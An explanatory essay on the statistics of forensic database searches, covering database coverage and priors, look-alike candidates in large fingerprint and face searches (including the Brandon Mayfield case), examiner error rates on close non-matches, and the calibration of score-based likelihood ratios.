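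*DNA database matches* (2020) finds that the odds on a single match depend on only three probabilities, concerning the match, the database and the matching person. When searchers know nothing about that person at first, their best estimate of the last one is the average for the whole pool.

### Adding "not in the pool" to the list of candidates

Software often returns several candidates of different strengths. In a paper on searching a DNA database for an unknown offender's relatives (familial searching), Slooten and Meester give a rule for weighing such candidates together. They multiply each person's likelihood ratio by that person's prior probability, and include an entry for "not in the pool" with a likelihood ratio of 1 and a prior probability of 1−c. They then divide each product by the sum of the products.

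Suppose that a pool holds a million equally likely people and has 50% coverage. The best candidate has a likelihood ratio of 1 million, the runner-up has 200,000, and everyone else's ratios add up to 300,000. The best candidate then has a 40% chance of being the right person, the runner-up 8%, and all the others together 12%. There is a 40% chance that the right person is not in the pool. A reviewer who assumed that the right person must be in the pool would give the best candidate a 67% chance, and a ranked list with no entry for "not in the pool" makes that mistake easy.

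### Can software detect that the person is absent?

The usual way to detect that a person isn't in the database is to reject matches below a similarity threshold, but a threshold that works for clear photographs can fail on blurred ones. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues, 2025) examines another sign, the ranks of the top candidate's other photographs, since police databases often hold several of the same person. If the candidate is the right person, those photographs should also rank near the top. They should rank much lower if he only looks similar, because the resemblance may come from a beard, an expression or the lighting in one picture.

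They tested the idea on MORPH, a research collection of mugshot-quality photographs, and on a smaller university collection. They took about 9,000 people from MORPH with at least five pictures each, used each person's newest picture as the trace, and put four others in the pool. They ran every search twice, once with the person's pictures in the pool and once without. A small neural network then learned to distinguish the two cases using only the ranks of the top candidate's three other photographs.

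With clear photographs, the network was right 88% to 99% of the time, depending on the recognition software and the demographic group. For African-American men, using AdaFace, a model designed for poor images, its accuracy was 97.7%, compared with 71% for a similarity threshold and 87% for CAFace, which combines each person's photographs into one comparison. When Bhatta and colleagues shrank the trace to 28 by 28 pixels, the network's accuracy fell to 93.3%, slightly below CAFace's 93.5%. With FaceNet, an older model, it fell to between 50% and 54%, little better than guessing.

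The threshold probably scored poorly partly because it was set very strictly, to accept only 1 absent person in 10,000. In later work from the same research group, a threshold tuned to balance the two kinds of error was over 99% accurate on clear photographs. The rank method also needs extra photographs of the top candidate, so it can't check someone with only one picture on file. Bhatta and colleagues trained a separate network for each demographic group and type of image damage, so a police force would have to identify both first.

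Coverage matters here too, because the person was present in exactly half of the test searches. If the network is right 97.7% of the time both when the person is present and when they are absent, a result of "present" has a likelihood ratio of about 42. With 5% coverage, that result would be right only about 69% of the time.

The later paper, *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues, 2026), ran each search with ten versions of AdaFace that differed only in their random starting values. It counted the person searched for as present only if all ten versions ranked the same identity first. On clear photographs, this rule accepted practically everyone present and rejected 92% to 94% of those absent. On images reduced to 14 by 14 pixels, it accepted only 28% to 46% of those present but still rejected at least 97% of those absent.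 On these tiny images, the threshold tuned on clear photographs accepted fewer than 2% of those present. Retuning the threshold for each condition made it about as accurate overall as the agreement rule, but police could not retune it without already knowing who was absent.

All the people in this test were Black men, the image damage was artificial, and the largest pool held about 13,000 people. Pangelinan and colleagues warn that a much larger pool makes it more likely that one look-alike will fool all ten versions. They know of no standard for deciding whether a person is in the pool, and say that systems in use may return a top candidate without checking this.

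### Setting a prior

Records of earlier searches can give a first estimate of coverage. A search returns nothing only if it fails to find the source and produces no false hit. If h is the share of searches that return a hit, f is the false positive identification rate, and cd is the chance that a search finds the source, then 1−h = (1−cd)(1−f). When 40% of searches return a hit and f is 10%, cd is 1 − 0.6/0.9, or 33%.

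For full DNA profiles, f is close to zero, so the hit rate is a fair estimate of coverage. *A cost–benefit analysis for use of large SNP panels* reports 15,784 hits from 33,398 sexual assault profiles uploaded to the US national DNA database, a rate of 47.3%. If the hits named people and did not just link unsolved crimes, this suggests coverage of around one half for such cases. The rate is weak evidence of coverage for other kinds of crime.

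A reviewer also has to divide the prior probability among individuals. The simplest way is to give everyone an equal share, as in Balding's example of the crime on an island. Statisticians call this example the island problem, and Slooten and Meester trace interest in it to *People v. Collins*, a 1968 California case in which prosecutors argued that only one couple in 12 million would fit the witnesses' description.

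In Balding's example, the matching islander has a 50% chance of being guilty if police tested one of the 101 islanders at random. If they instead tested people until someone had the trait, and kept no record of how many they tested, the probability would be 63%. Finding the trait in a randomly chosen islander suggests that it may be unusually common on the island, but finding it through a search that was bound to find somebody does not. If police tested everyone and found only one person with the trait, he would certainly be the culprit.

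Real suspects differ in where they live and what opportunity they had to commit the crime. Slooten and Meester consider a population split into groups of 10 million and 100,000 people, with the culprit equally likely to be in either. The smaller group might be the town where the crime took place. Each resident is then 100 times as likely to be the source as each outsider. If police test one person and find a match with a random match probability of 1 in 10 million, the probability that he is the source is 98% for a resident and 33% for an outsider.

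Raymond Easton's case shows the danger of ignoring distance. According to Prison Legal News' *Cold Case Hits Use Vastly Exaggerated DNA “Match” Statistics*, a British database search matched him to a robbery at six markers, with a random match probability of 1 in 37 million. Police charged him, then learned that he lived 170 miles away and had a solid alibi, and tests of more markers cleared him. If 20 million other men had been equally likely sources, the match would have implied a 65% probability that he was the source. If the distance made him a tenth as likely as the average man, that probability would have been 16%, before considering the alibi.

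It is hard to choose the reference class, the group whose frequency sets a person's prior. Easton could be counted among residents of Britain, men living 170 miles from the robbery, or people on the DNA database, and each group would give a different prior. It also matters who counts as a possible source. DNA-VIEW's *Realistic matching odds* puts the odds against a coincidental match at about 100 trillion to 1 for a typical American profile, but at perhaps a million to 1 if the source might be the suspect's brother.

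No formula picks the right reference class, but a reviewer can choose one before seeing the hit and prefer facts about the crime, such as who had access to the building, to facts about types of people. The reviewer can then try another reasonable class. If the conclusion changes, it depends more on the choice of class than on the match.

Arrest records are an especially awkward basis for estimating how likely it is that the right person was in the pool. In the earlier DNA example, treating people on file as ten times as likely as others to be the right person raised the probability from 50% to 91%. But arrest records partly reflect where police have looked, and only people in the pool can be falsely matched. If a group makes up 10% of the population and 40% of the pool, its members are six times as likely as other people to be falsely matched, even when the software is equally accurate for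 everyone. *The Influence of Relatives on the Efficiency and Error Rate* (Rohlfs, Murphy and colleagues, 2013) raises the same concern about familial searching.

Unequal exposure can have much larger effects when software counts coincidences. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, imagines a system that checks 1,000 indicators, such as visits to particular places, and flags anyone who matches at least 15. Innocent people have a 0.5% chance of matching each indicator, so they average five matches, and about 226 in a million are flagged. For a group with twice the exposure, which averages ten matches, the same calculation gives about 83,000 in a million, nearly 370 times as many.

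### Priors and the presumption of innocence

Courts presume a defendant innocent until the prosecution proves otherwise, and a prior seems to assign him some guilt in advance. But a prior of zero would make conviction impossible whatever the evidence, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, raised a related concern about hits in 2012 testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, which GAO cites. It argued that false positives put more of a burden on defendants to show that they are not the person the system identified.

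One reply is that the presumption of innocence is a rule about who has to prove the case. A juror can follow it by assuming at the start that the defendant is no more likely to be the source than anyone else who could have left the trace. With 10 million possible sources, the prior is 1 in 10 million. But this assumption protects the defendant less when there are fewer possible sources. If only two people could have entered the room where the trace was found, the prior is 50%.

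Someone who leaves out the prior still assumes one. Treating a likelihood ratio of 10 million as odds of 10 million to 1 implicitly assumes that the defendant had a 50% chance of being the source before the test, which is much less favorable to him than a prior of 1 in 10 million.

Leaving the prior to the judge or jury works only if the expert's likelihood ratio does not already include a prior. Some ratios depend on how likely the culprit is to belong to the suspect's own group. Slooten and Meester suggest setting that probability to 1, which never overstates the evidence. They also doubt that a court would accept a calculation that treats everyone as equally likely. The prior in all these calculations concerns who left the trace. *Lottery paradox, DNA evidence and other stories* (2021) points out that this leaves legal guilt undecided, since a person can leave blood or appear on camera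 without having committed the crime.

The objection is strongest against priors based on arrest records or group membership. Even when these priors carry some statistical information, a court may have good reasons of fairness to keep them from a jury. Investigators have more freedom in deciding where to look first, but they must not count the same fact twice. If police search only photographs of convicted burglars, the convictions have already raised their estimate of the chance that the right person is in the pool. Because everyone in the pool has a burglary conviction, it gives police no further reason to believe that the man they found is the right one.

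## Why large searches find close look-alikes

No two photographs of the same face are identical, and the same is true of fingerprints and tool marks, so software can only rank records by similarity. The larger the pool, the more similar the closest wrong candidate usually is. Full DNA profiles, by contrast, either agree at every marker or they don't, so a larger search doesn't make a coincidental match any closer.

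Suppose wrong people's scores follow a bell curve. In a pool of 1,000, the highest wrong score will typically be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average wrong score. In a pool of a million it will be about 4.8, and in a pool of 100 million about 5.7. The right person's score doesn't change with the size of the pool, because it depends only on that person's record and the trace. If that score is 5 standard deviations above the average wrong score, the right person will usually come first among a million people, but about 29 wrong people will score higher among 100 million.

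Tests of real software show the same drift. NIST's *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (2019) reports more than 300,000 searches for people who were not in the pool, using pools of 1.6 million and 12 million people. Wrong candidates tended to score higher in the larger pool, which NIST attributes to the pool containing more similar people. These scores are medians, so they describe typical wrong candidates, not the rate of false hits.

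People notice the closer resemblance too. In *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026), volunteers studied pictures of a man and then looked for him in a lineup of six photographs. Some lineups included him. Others replaced him with the software's best wrong candidate from a pool of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 images, while the other five photographs stayed the same. The larger the pool, the more likely volunteers were to make a wrong identification, and the more confident they were in it. The experiment used only eight target men, all Black. The other five photographs ranked 21st to 25th in similarity in the pool of 5,000, so the best candidate from that pool was bound to resemble the target more closely than they did.

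Better software does not remove the problem. Argueta and colleagues cite an experiment in which examiners did worse with candidate lists from newer, more accurate software, because the wrong faces on those lists were easier to confuse with the right one.

### What the growth of false hits depends on

NIST's basic model, in which the false positive identification rate is roughly the false match rate times the number of records, treats all records alike. For faces, the make-up of the pool matters as well, because software confuses people of the same sex, age group and ancestry more often than others. NIST therefore extends the model by adding up the groups. The number of people in each group is multiplied by the rate at which the software confuses them with someone from the group of the person searched for:

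expected false hits = (n₁ × p₁) + (n₂ × p₂) + …

Suppose a pool of a million includes 300,000 people from the same group as the person in the image, and the software falsely matches him with 1 in a million of them and 1 in 20 million of everyone else. The expected number of false hits is 0.3 + 0.035, or about a third. Adding a million people from other groups would raise it by 0.05, while adding a million from his own group would raise it by 1. For fingerprints and irises, NIST says, researchers generally hold that the false match rate does not vary by group, so the expected number of false hits depends on the total number of records, whichever groups they come from.

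The model fails for a sizeable minority of face recognition algorithms. These algorithms adjust their scores so that the highest wrong scores stay about the same as the pool grows, which keeps the false positive identification rate constant. This helps when the software reports only candidates above a threshold. But however the scores are adjusted, the closest stranger among 12 million people will still tend to look more like the trace than the closest among 1.6 million. An examiner who receives the top 50 candidates regardless of score will still see that stranger.

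### Random pairs and selected candidates

None of this justifies the discount for database size that the National Research Council's committee proposed in 1996. A sound likelihood ratio for the pair doesn't need to be divided by the size of the pool, because the candidate's photograph would be just as similar to the trace if the pool contained nobody else. Some wrong people in a large pool will have high ratios, but the low prior odds for each person keep those ratios from being misleading.

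It is a mistake to apply an error rate measured on random pairs to a candidate that a search selected. Most random pairs of fingerprints or faces look nothing alike, so examiners and software rarely confuse them, but the search has already excluded those easy pairs.

*Biometric Performance as a Function of Gallery Size* (2019) shows that the pairwise error rate is a poor guide to how well a search performs. In its tests with simulated data and face images, the equal error rate (the rate at the threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally common) stayed stable as the pool grew, but the share of searches that ranked the right person first depended on pool size. To keep that share constant as the pool grew from 1,000 to 10,000, the software needed more features from each face, and the number rose with the logarithm of the pool size.

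A reviewer can account for the selection by starting with the prior odds from before the search and counting the candidate's similarity once, using a likelihood ratio for the pair. Alternatively, the reviewer can start with the chance that a hit from this search is right and update it with an examiner's opinion, using error rates measured on search hits. A reviewer who starts with that chance but uses error rates from random pairs counts much of the resemblance twice.

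### The fingerprint that matched Brandon Mayfield

On 11 March 2004, terrorists bombed several commuter trains in Madrid, killing about 200 people. Spanish police found a plastic bag of detonators in a stolen van near one of the stations. They sent images of fingerprints from the investigation, including one from the bag, to the FBI through Interpol. The official inquiry, the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), describes what happened next.

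An FBI examiner marked seven features on the print from the bag and searched three databases, covering people with arrest records, people fingerprinted for military service or government jobs, and suspected terrorists. The FBI's system held the prints of more than 47 million people. It returned up to 20 candidates from each database, and the examiner found no match on two of the lists. He decided that the fourth-ranked candidate from the arrest database was the source. He looked up the name, Brandon Mayfield, only after deciding this. Police had taken Mayfield's prints in 1985, when he was a teenager, over a charge that was later dismissed.

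A second examiner confirmed the identification on 19 March, and a unit chief agreed. The FBI put Mayfield, by then a lawyer in Oregon, under 24-hour surveillance and secretly searched his home and office. Agents learned that he was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute, but they found nothing that specifically linked him to the bombings.

On 13 April, the Spanish police reported that their comparison was negative. Two days later, the FBI's examiners replied that they were "absolutely confident", without finding out why the Spanish disagreed. When journalists began asking about an American suspect, the FBI feared that Mayfield might flee or destroy evidence, and on 6 May it arrested him as a material witness. On 19 May, an expert appointed by the court also concluded that the print was his. But by then the Spanish police had traced the print to an Algerian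 man, Ouhnane Daoud. The court released Mayfield to home detention on 20 May, and the FBI withdrew its identification four days later.

Daoud's prints were not in the FBI's database, so every candidate on all three lists was wrong. The software had still found the closest prints available, as it was designed to do. In its chapter on the causes of the error, the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General warned that searching so many records brings up the prints most likely to mislead an examiner.

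Ten of the features the FBI used to identify Mayfield also matched Daoud's finger in position, direction and the number of ridges between them. The inquiry found no systematic study of how rare this is, only anecdotal reports, none of which showed more than eight or nine such features in prints from different people. The court's expert later said he had never seen or read of two people's prints sharing even eight. Such experience gives an informal estimate of the error rate, but it was a poor guide to the best candidates from a search of 47 million people.

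The examiner's errors also contributed to the identification. Five of the 15 matching features on his chart had no counterpart on Daoud's finger. The inquiry concluded that he had read them into a blurred print after seeing Mayfield's. He also changed the type or position of five of the seven features he had marked before the search, each time to fit Mayfield's print better. In four of those cases, his original reading was right. The upper left part of the print did not fit Mayfield's at all. The examiners attributed this part to a separate touch, possibly by another person, although the ridges ran continuously across the gap.

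Some members of an outside panel blamed the error on too much faith in the search software. The inspector general disagreed, because the software had offered 20 candidates and the same examiner had searched at least seven other prints from the case without declaring a match. The inquiry also found that the laboratory did not know Mayfield's religion when it first identified him, but that his religion and his work for a convicted terrorist probably contributed to the examiners' later failure to reconsider.

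One panel member had spent 14 years on a board that investigated mistaken identifications by certified examiners. He recalled 25 to 30 such errors, all but one involving candidates from computer searches. This fits the idea that searches find look-alikes close enough to mislead examiners, but he did not say what share of all comparisons came from searches, so his recollection cannot be used to estimate how much riskier searches are.

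A smaller database would have been less likely to contain a print like Mayfield's, but it would also have contained fewer real culprits. In simulations of fingerprint databases of different sizes, the chance that the database included the culprit rose with size and then levelled off, while the number of close look-alikes kept growing. The ability to tell true matches from look-alikes therefore improved at first and later declined, which suggests that there is a best size. This result is about the average search and does not mean that any particular pair of prints is weaker evidence.

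### How often look-alikes fool examiners

Fingerprint examiners call a print like Mayfield's a close non-match. *Coping with Close Non-Matches in Latent Print Comparison (re-)Training* (Eldridge, De Donno and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a print from a different source that corresponds to the trace more closely than a randomly selected print would. Examiners rarely see known examples in training because finding them takes so long. To build a library of them, Eldridge and colleagues collected about 5,500 marks from 100 volunteers. Ten experts chose the areas of skin most likely to have a look-alike, such as simple arches and clusters of ridges that all end in the same direction, and police laboratories then searched for them in large databases.

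The most alarming error rates come from Koehler and Liu (2021), *Fingerprint error rate on close non‐matches*, who put two close non-matches into a mandatory proficiency test for 125 fingerprint agencies in China. For one pair, 17 of 107 agencies (15.9%) wrongly reported that the prints came from the same finger, and for the other, 27 of 96 (28.1%) did. With so few answers, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 9.5% to 24.2% for the first pair and 19.4% to 38.2% for the second. Even if every agency left out of these counts had avoided the error, the rates would be 13.6% and 21.6%.

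Eldridge and colleagues report that 11 of 124 examiners in one earlier study and 3 of 29 in another had wrongly matched the first pair. They also describe a 2012 test that used five close non-matches from a database of about 600 million fingerprint images. The 158 experts who took it had a false positive rate of only 2.2%. So close non-matches differ a good deal in how likely they are to mislead examiners.

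A much larger study points the other way. Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*, tested 156 practising examiners on candidates from the FBI's current search system. Each examiner received 100 pairs, 20 from the same finger and 80 from different people, without knowing the proportions. The 14,224 responses were distributed as follows:

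| Response | Same finger | Different people |
|---|---|---|
| Same source | 62.6% | 0.2% |
| Different source | 4.2% | 69.8% |
| Inconclusive | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Print not usable | 15.8% | 17.2% |

One participant made most of the false identifications, and no two examiners made the same one. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* reports that an earlier FBI study found a false positive rate of 0.1%. Hicklin and colleagues had worried that the newer system's size and power would lead to more false identifications, but found no evidence of this. They suggest that some agencies' precautions for handling search results may be working.

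The gap between 0.2% and 15.9% probably comes mainly from the choice of pairs. Koehler and Liu chose two pairs because they were hard. Hicklin and colleagues used 151 wrong pairs from searches, and even the top result of a search is often easy to rule out.

The two results are compatible. In *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*, To and Cuellar (2026) count 11,394 responses to the wrong pairs, or about 75 for each pair. A pair as confusing as Koehler and Liu's easier one would have fooled about 12 of those 75 examiners. Since no pair fooled more than one, the sample almost certainly contained no pair that confusing. But a sample of 151 could easily miss such pairs if they are rare. If 2% of wrong search results were that confusing, a random sample of 151 would have about a 5% chance of including none. The prints in this sample also came from only 23 people,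 so it may be less varied than its size suggests.

The test-takers differed too. Koehler and Liu's test was compulsory, whereas studies like the FBI's may attract better examiners than average. Khan and Carriquiry (2023), in *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies*, found evidence of this in a well-known firearms study. Using data from a fingerprint study, they also showed that ignoring unanswered questions probably makes error rates look too low. In the 2025 study, about 9% of the expected 15,600 responses (156 examiners with 100 pairs each) are missing.

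An average can also hide a careless examiner. A false identification rate of 0.2% corresponds to roughly 23 errors. If one person made most of them on about 80 wrong pairs, that person's error rate was above 10%, while everyone else's was about 0.1% or less. A reviewer who receives a single examiner's opinion usually doesn't know whether that examiner is careless.

Better software may reduce the danger in practice by giving examiners fewer chances to make mistakes. Knorr and Davis report in *Next Generation Identification system* that the FBI laboratory now compares fewer candidates per search because its matching algorithm has become more accurate. Making fewer comparisons does not explain the low error rate in the 2025 study, which measured errors per comparison.

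### What an examiner's "same source" adds

These error rates give a likelihood ratio for the examiner's opinion. In the 2025 figures, examiners say "same source" for 62.6% of true pairs and 0.2% of wrong ones, so the ratio is 0.626/0.002, or about 313. If examiners recognise 90% of true pairs, the ratio for a look-alike as close as Koehler and Liu's easier pair is 0.90/0.159, or about 6. For one as close as their harder pair, it is about 3.

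Whether the ratio is 313 or 6 matters most when the search itself was weak. Take two searches from the earlier calculation, each with a 90% detection rate and one expected false hit. With 50% coverage, a single hit had a 45% chance of being right, and with 5% coverage a 4.5% chance. An examiner now compares the hit with the trace and says "same source":

| Coverage | Before the examiner's opinion | After, with a ratio of 313 | After, with a ratio of 6 |
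|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 99.6% | 83% |
| 5% | 4.5% | 94% | 22% |

The ratio of 313 is a reasonable starting point for an ordinary fingerprint candidate from a search like the FBI's, if the examiner is typical. It is too high for a blurred trace with few features and a candidate that the examiner found hard to rule out. Koehler and Liu conclude that a reported identification may lose much of its value as evidence where the risk of close non-matches is high. Nobody has yet measured how often close non-matches turn up in casework, so a reviewer with a difficult pair should calculate the result with both ratios.

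### Comparisons that nobody counts

What looks like a single comparison can involve a search. *Hidden multiple comparisons increase forensic error rates* (Vanderplas, Carriquiry and Hofmann, 2024) describes an examiner checking whether a pair of pliers cut a wire found at a crime scene. A blade leaves fine scratches on the wire it cuts. The examiner cuts a sheet of metal with the pliers, then slides the wire along the cut edge until the scratches line up.

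If the blade is 15 millimetres long and the wire 2 millimetres wide, there are 7.5 separate positions along the edge. The blade has two sides, which makes at least 15 comparisons. Software that slides the wire along one pixel at a time makes about 40,000, though these overlap so much that they are far from independent.

Vanderplas and colleagues found no error rates for wires, so they used rates from studies of marks on bullets and cartridge cases, which averaged 2%. If each of 15 independent comparisons has a 2% chance of a false match, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.98¹⁵, or 26%. They conclude that wire comparisons under current methods may not be reliable enough for court.

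The 26% is a rough guide. Examiners in the bullet studies also had to line up the marks, so the 2% may already include some hidden comparisons. The 26% is also the chance that the whole procedure produces a false match somewhere, not a measure of the strength of one particular match. To measure that strength, an examiner would have to compare the best alignment between this wire and this blade with the best alignments between the wire and other blades. Comparing it with random alignments would repeat the mistake of judging a search's top candidate by an error rate for random pairs.

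More tools mean more comparisons. In a 2025 talk, also called *Hidden Multiple Comparisons Increase Forensic Error Rates*, Vanderplas reported having about 982 centimetres of easily accessible blade at home. A 2-millimetre wire would fit in roughly 4,900 separate places along that length, before counting both sides of each blade. Vanderplas also described Oregon, where three firearms examiners serve the whole state. Most firearms evidence there goes through a ballistics database first, and the examiners receive the promising leads. Vanderplas warned that this arrangement could produce false positives "by design".

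Vanderplas and colleagues want every report that relies on a database to state how many items the search covered, how many results it returned and how many an examiner compared by hand. For example, a firearms examiner might search 1,000 entries, ask for the 20 closest and examine five. The talk added that defence lawyers should ask how the laboratory confirms a result and whether examiners saw the search results before they began. With these figures, a reviewer can estimate how many false hits to expect and tell whether the candidate was one of five suspects or the closest of 47 million people. To judge the examiner's opinion, the reviewer also needs an error rate measured on pairs that were about as hard to tell apart.

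## Turning a similarity score into a likelihood ratio

A likelihood ratio for a hit can come from an examiner's opinion or from the software's similarity score, but the score needs converting first. Face recognition software turns each image into a list of numbers and usually scores a pair by how closely the two lists point in the same direction, so a score of 0.98 does not mean a 98% chance that the two images show the same person. If the developers squared every score on a scale from 0 to 1, the software would rank candidates in the same order, but 0.98 would become 0.96.

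What matters is how often pairs of the same person and pairs of different people reach that score. (A language model's statement that it is 98% sure needs a similar check.)

### From a score to posterior odds

Take a still from a shop camera that scores 0.98 against a police photograph. A laboratory first collects pairs of images for which it knows the right answer, each made up of a similar still and a similar photograph. It then runs them all through the same version of the software and counts the scores close to 0.98. In this invented example, it finds:

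| | Same person | Different people |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs tested | 2,000 | 100,000 |
| Scores from 0.975 to 0.985 | 60 (3%) | 20 (0.02%) |
| Scores of 0.975 or higher | 400 (20%) | 30 (0.03%) |

A score near 0.98 has a probability of 3% if the images show the same person and 0.02% if they do not. The likelihood ratio is 0.03/0.0002, or 150.

If other evidence had given the man in the photograph a 10% chance of being the man in the still, his prior odds were 1 to 9. The score raises them to about 17 to 1, a probability of 94%. But if he came from a search of a million records with 50% coverage and no other evidence pointed to him, his prior odds were about 1 to 2 million, and the same score raises them only to about 1 to 13,000. Such a search would return about 300 wrong people with scores of 0.975 or higher.

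Of the 80 test pairs that scored close to 0.98, 60 (75%) showed the same person. That percentage depends on how many same-person and different-person pairs the laboratory collected, so it would be a mistake to report it as the probability of a match. The odds that a pair showed the same person were 3 to 1 among those 80 pairs and 1 to 50 in the whole test set. Dividing 3 by 1/50 gives a likelihood ratio of 150 again.

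The bottom row gives a ratio of 0.20/0.0003, or 667, which is right for a reviewer who knows only that the hit passed a threshold of 0.975. A reviewer who can see that the score was 0.98 should use 150, because the hit only just passed. *Defence Against the Modern Arts* (2019), a critique of score-based likelihood ratios, makes a similar distinction. Score-based ratios use the probability of the observed score, whereas the fingerprint program FRStat divides one tail probability by another.

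### Which pairs belong in the comparison

The different-person pairs have to reflect the same pool of possible sources as the prior odds. Suppose that one random pair of people in ten agrees in sex and age group, and that nearly all high scores between different people come from those pairs. Among them, the rate of scores near 0.98 is then 0.2% instead of 0.02%, and the likelihood ratio is 15 instead of 150. A reviewer who starts from 10 million people of both sexes and all ages can use 150, while one who has already narrowed the pool to a million men of about the right age has to use 15. Both get the same posterior odds. Combining the narrower prior with the ratio of 150 counts the man's sex and age twice and makes the posterior odds ten times too high.

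Image quality matters as much, because blur lowers the scores of same-person pairs. A middling score that would be evidence against a match between two passport photographs may be evidence for one when the trace is a poor still. *3D Face Reconstruction* (2023), a review of forensic uses of face models, says the conversion needs a substantial amount of data that resemble the case in quality and demographic group. In *Improved likelihood ratios for face recognition in surveillance video* (2024), Macarulla Rodriguez, Geradts and colleagues got more accurate ratios from reference images that shared attributes such as pose and expression with the case than from random images.

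A laboratory also has to choose which faces to pair. It can score random pairs of strangers, or it can score this particular trace against many strangers. The second method shows whether the trace is a blurred, ordinary-looking face that resembles many faces in the database. The two methods can give different ratios for the same score, and neither is simply wrong, because the first measures how strangers score against each other in general and the second measures how they score against this trace.

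### Fitting a curve to the scores

Counting scores in narrow bands works badly when few pairs fall in each band, so laboratories usually fit a curve. Logistic regression, the commonest method, assumes that the logarithm of the likelihood ratio rises in a straight line with the score:

log₁₀(likelihood ratio) = a + b × score

The computer chooses a and b to fit the known pairs, after allowing for how many of each kind the test set contains. If b is 100, each extra 0.01 of score multiplies the ratio by ten. The ratio of 150 at 0.98 would then become 15,000 at 1.00, even if no test pair had scored that high. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (Geradts, 2026) therefore combines logistic regression with ELUB, a method that sets upper and lower limits on the reported ratios.

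Monotone fitting assumes only that a higher score never means weaker evidence. The usual procedure, called pool adjacent violators, sorts the known pairs by score and merges neighboring groups wherever the share of same-person pairs falls as the score rises, such as from 70% in one group to 60% in the next. It repeats this until the share never falls. The method can fit a curve of any rising shape, but it gives an infinite likelihood ratio for scores above that of the highest-scoring known different-person pair.

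### Checking the calibration

A likelihood ratio of 1,000 is calibrated if pairs with that ratio are 1,000 times as common among same-source pairs as among different-source pairs. If a method is calibrated, no more than 1 in 1,000 different-source pairs can receive a ratio of 1,000 or higher. Otherwise, same-source pairs with such ratios would have to make up more than 100% of all same-source pairs. A method that exceeds this limit on a large set of new pairs overstates the evidence.

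The log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr, sums up performance in one number:

Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-source pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) over different-source pairs]

Here LR is the likelihood ratio that the method gives each pair. A ratio of 100 adds a penalty of 0.014 if the pair has the same source, but 6.7 if it does not. A method that always gives a ratio of 1 is uninformative and has a Cllr of exactly 1. A perfect method would score 0, and a method that is more misleading than informative can score above 1.

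A method that gives 99% of same-source pairs a likelihood ratio of 100 and the rest 1/100, and does the reverse for different-source pairs, has a Cllr of 0.08. If it reported 10,000 and 1/10,000 instead, it would separate the pairs equally well, but its Cllr would rise to 0.13 because its errors would be much more misleading. *Gaussian Mixture Models of Between-Source Variation for Likelihood Ratio Computation* shows how to split Cllr into a part that reflects how well the method separates pairs and a part that reflects calibration. Refitting the ratios with pool adjacent violators gives the lowest Cllr that the method's ranking of pairs allows, and the rest is calibration error.

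Van Lierop, Ramos and colleagues (2024) studied 136 publications on automated systems in *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science* and found it unclear what counts as a "good" Cllr. Cllr values from an easy set of images are not comparable with those from a hard one.

### Why a small test cannot support a huge ratio

Even if none of 1,000 different-source pairs reaches a certain score, the true rate at which such pairs reach it may be above zero. If the pairs are independent, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 3/n, where n is the number of pairs, so the rate could be as high as 0.3%. The table shows the largest likelihood ratio that such a result supports if 90% of same-source pairs reach the score.

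| Different-source pairs, none reaching the score | Highest plausible rate | Largest supported ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 300 |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30,000 |
| 10 million | 3 in 10 million | 3 million |

A person in a pool of 10 million with 50% coverage starts with odds of about 1 to 20 million. A likelihood ratio of 30,000 raises those odds only to about 1 to 670, so even a test with 100,000 pairs cannot show that a face score alone identifies someone in a pool of that size.

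In *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, Lund and Iyer (2017) used artificial fingerprints to demonstrate the problem. They made two impressions of each of 10,000 simulated fingers, degraded one impression from each pair, and scored 10,000 same-finger pairs and 100,000 different-finger pairs. The highest score for different fingers was 36, while same-finger scores went up to 227. At a score of 37, the data set a lower limit on the likelihood ratio but no upper limit. Any single figure for such a score depends on an assumption about how quickly the distribution of different-finger scores falls above 36.

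The number of comparisons can also make a test look larger than it is. In Geradts's study, SCface, a widely used collection of surveillance images, yields 198,237 comparisons, but it contains only 130 people, who form 8,385 different pairs. The same faces therefore recur in many comparisons, which are far from independent.

### How well the method works on faces

Macarulla Rodriguez and colleagues tested three face recognition systems on a 2015 proficiency test in which 18 participants compared mugshots with surveillance video. ArcFace had a Cllr close to 1, so its likelihood ratios were almost useless, and Facenet reached 0.8. The newest system, QMagFace, reached 0.26 when the researchers gave clearer frames more weight, and 0.13 with the best way of pairing frames and photographs. The human experts scored about 0.45. But the 0.13 probably overstates QMagFace's performance, because it is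 the best result from many combinations and the test had only 17 comparisons.

The researchers also tried sharpening the video with CodeFormer, a program that restores blurred faces. The pictures scored higher on automated measures of image quality, but the likelihood ratios got worse. Such programs generate plausible detail that may not belong to the person in the video.

Geradts's study, from November 2026, is much larger. It used image generators to create 4,991 artificial people from 18 ancestry groups and made 689,484 comparisons with eight systems, including a commercial one that forensic laboratories use. The last column gives the share of same-person pairs that the commercial system missed at a threshold where it wrongly matched 1 in 1,000 different-person pairs.

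| Image compared with a passport photograph | Cllr, best to worst system | Missed by the commercial system |
|---|---|---|
| Clear picture in an everyday scene | 0.09 to 0.20 | 13% |
| Simulated camera still | 0.12 to 0.20 | 17% |
| Simulated surveillance video | 0.35 to 0.50 | 44% |

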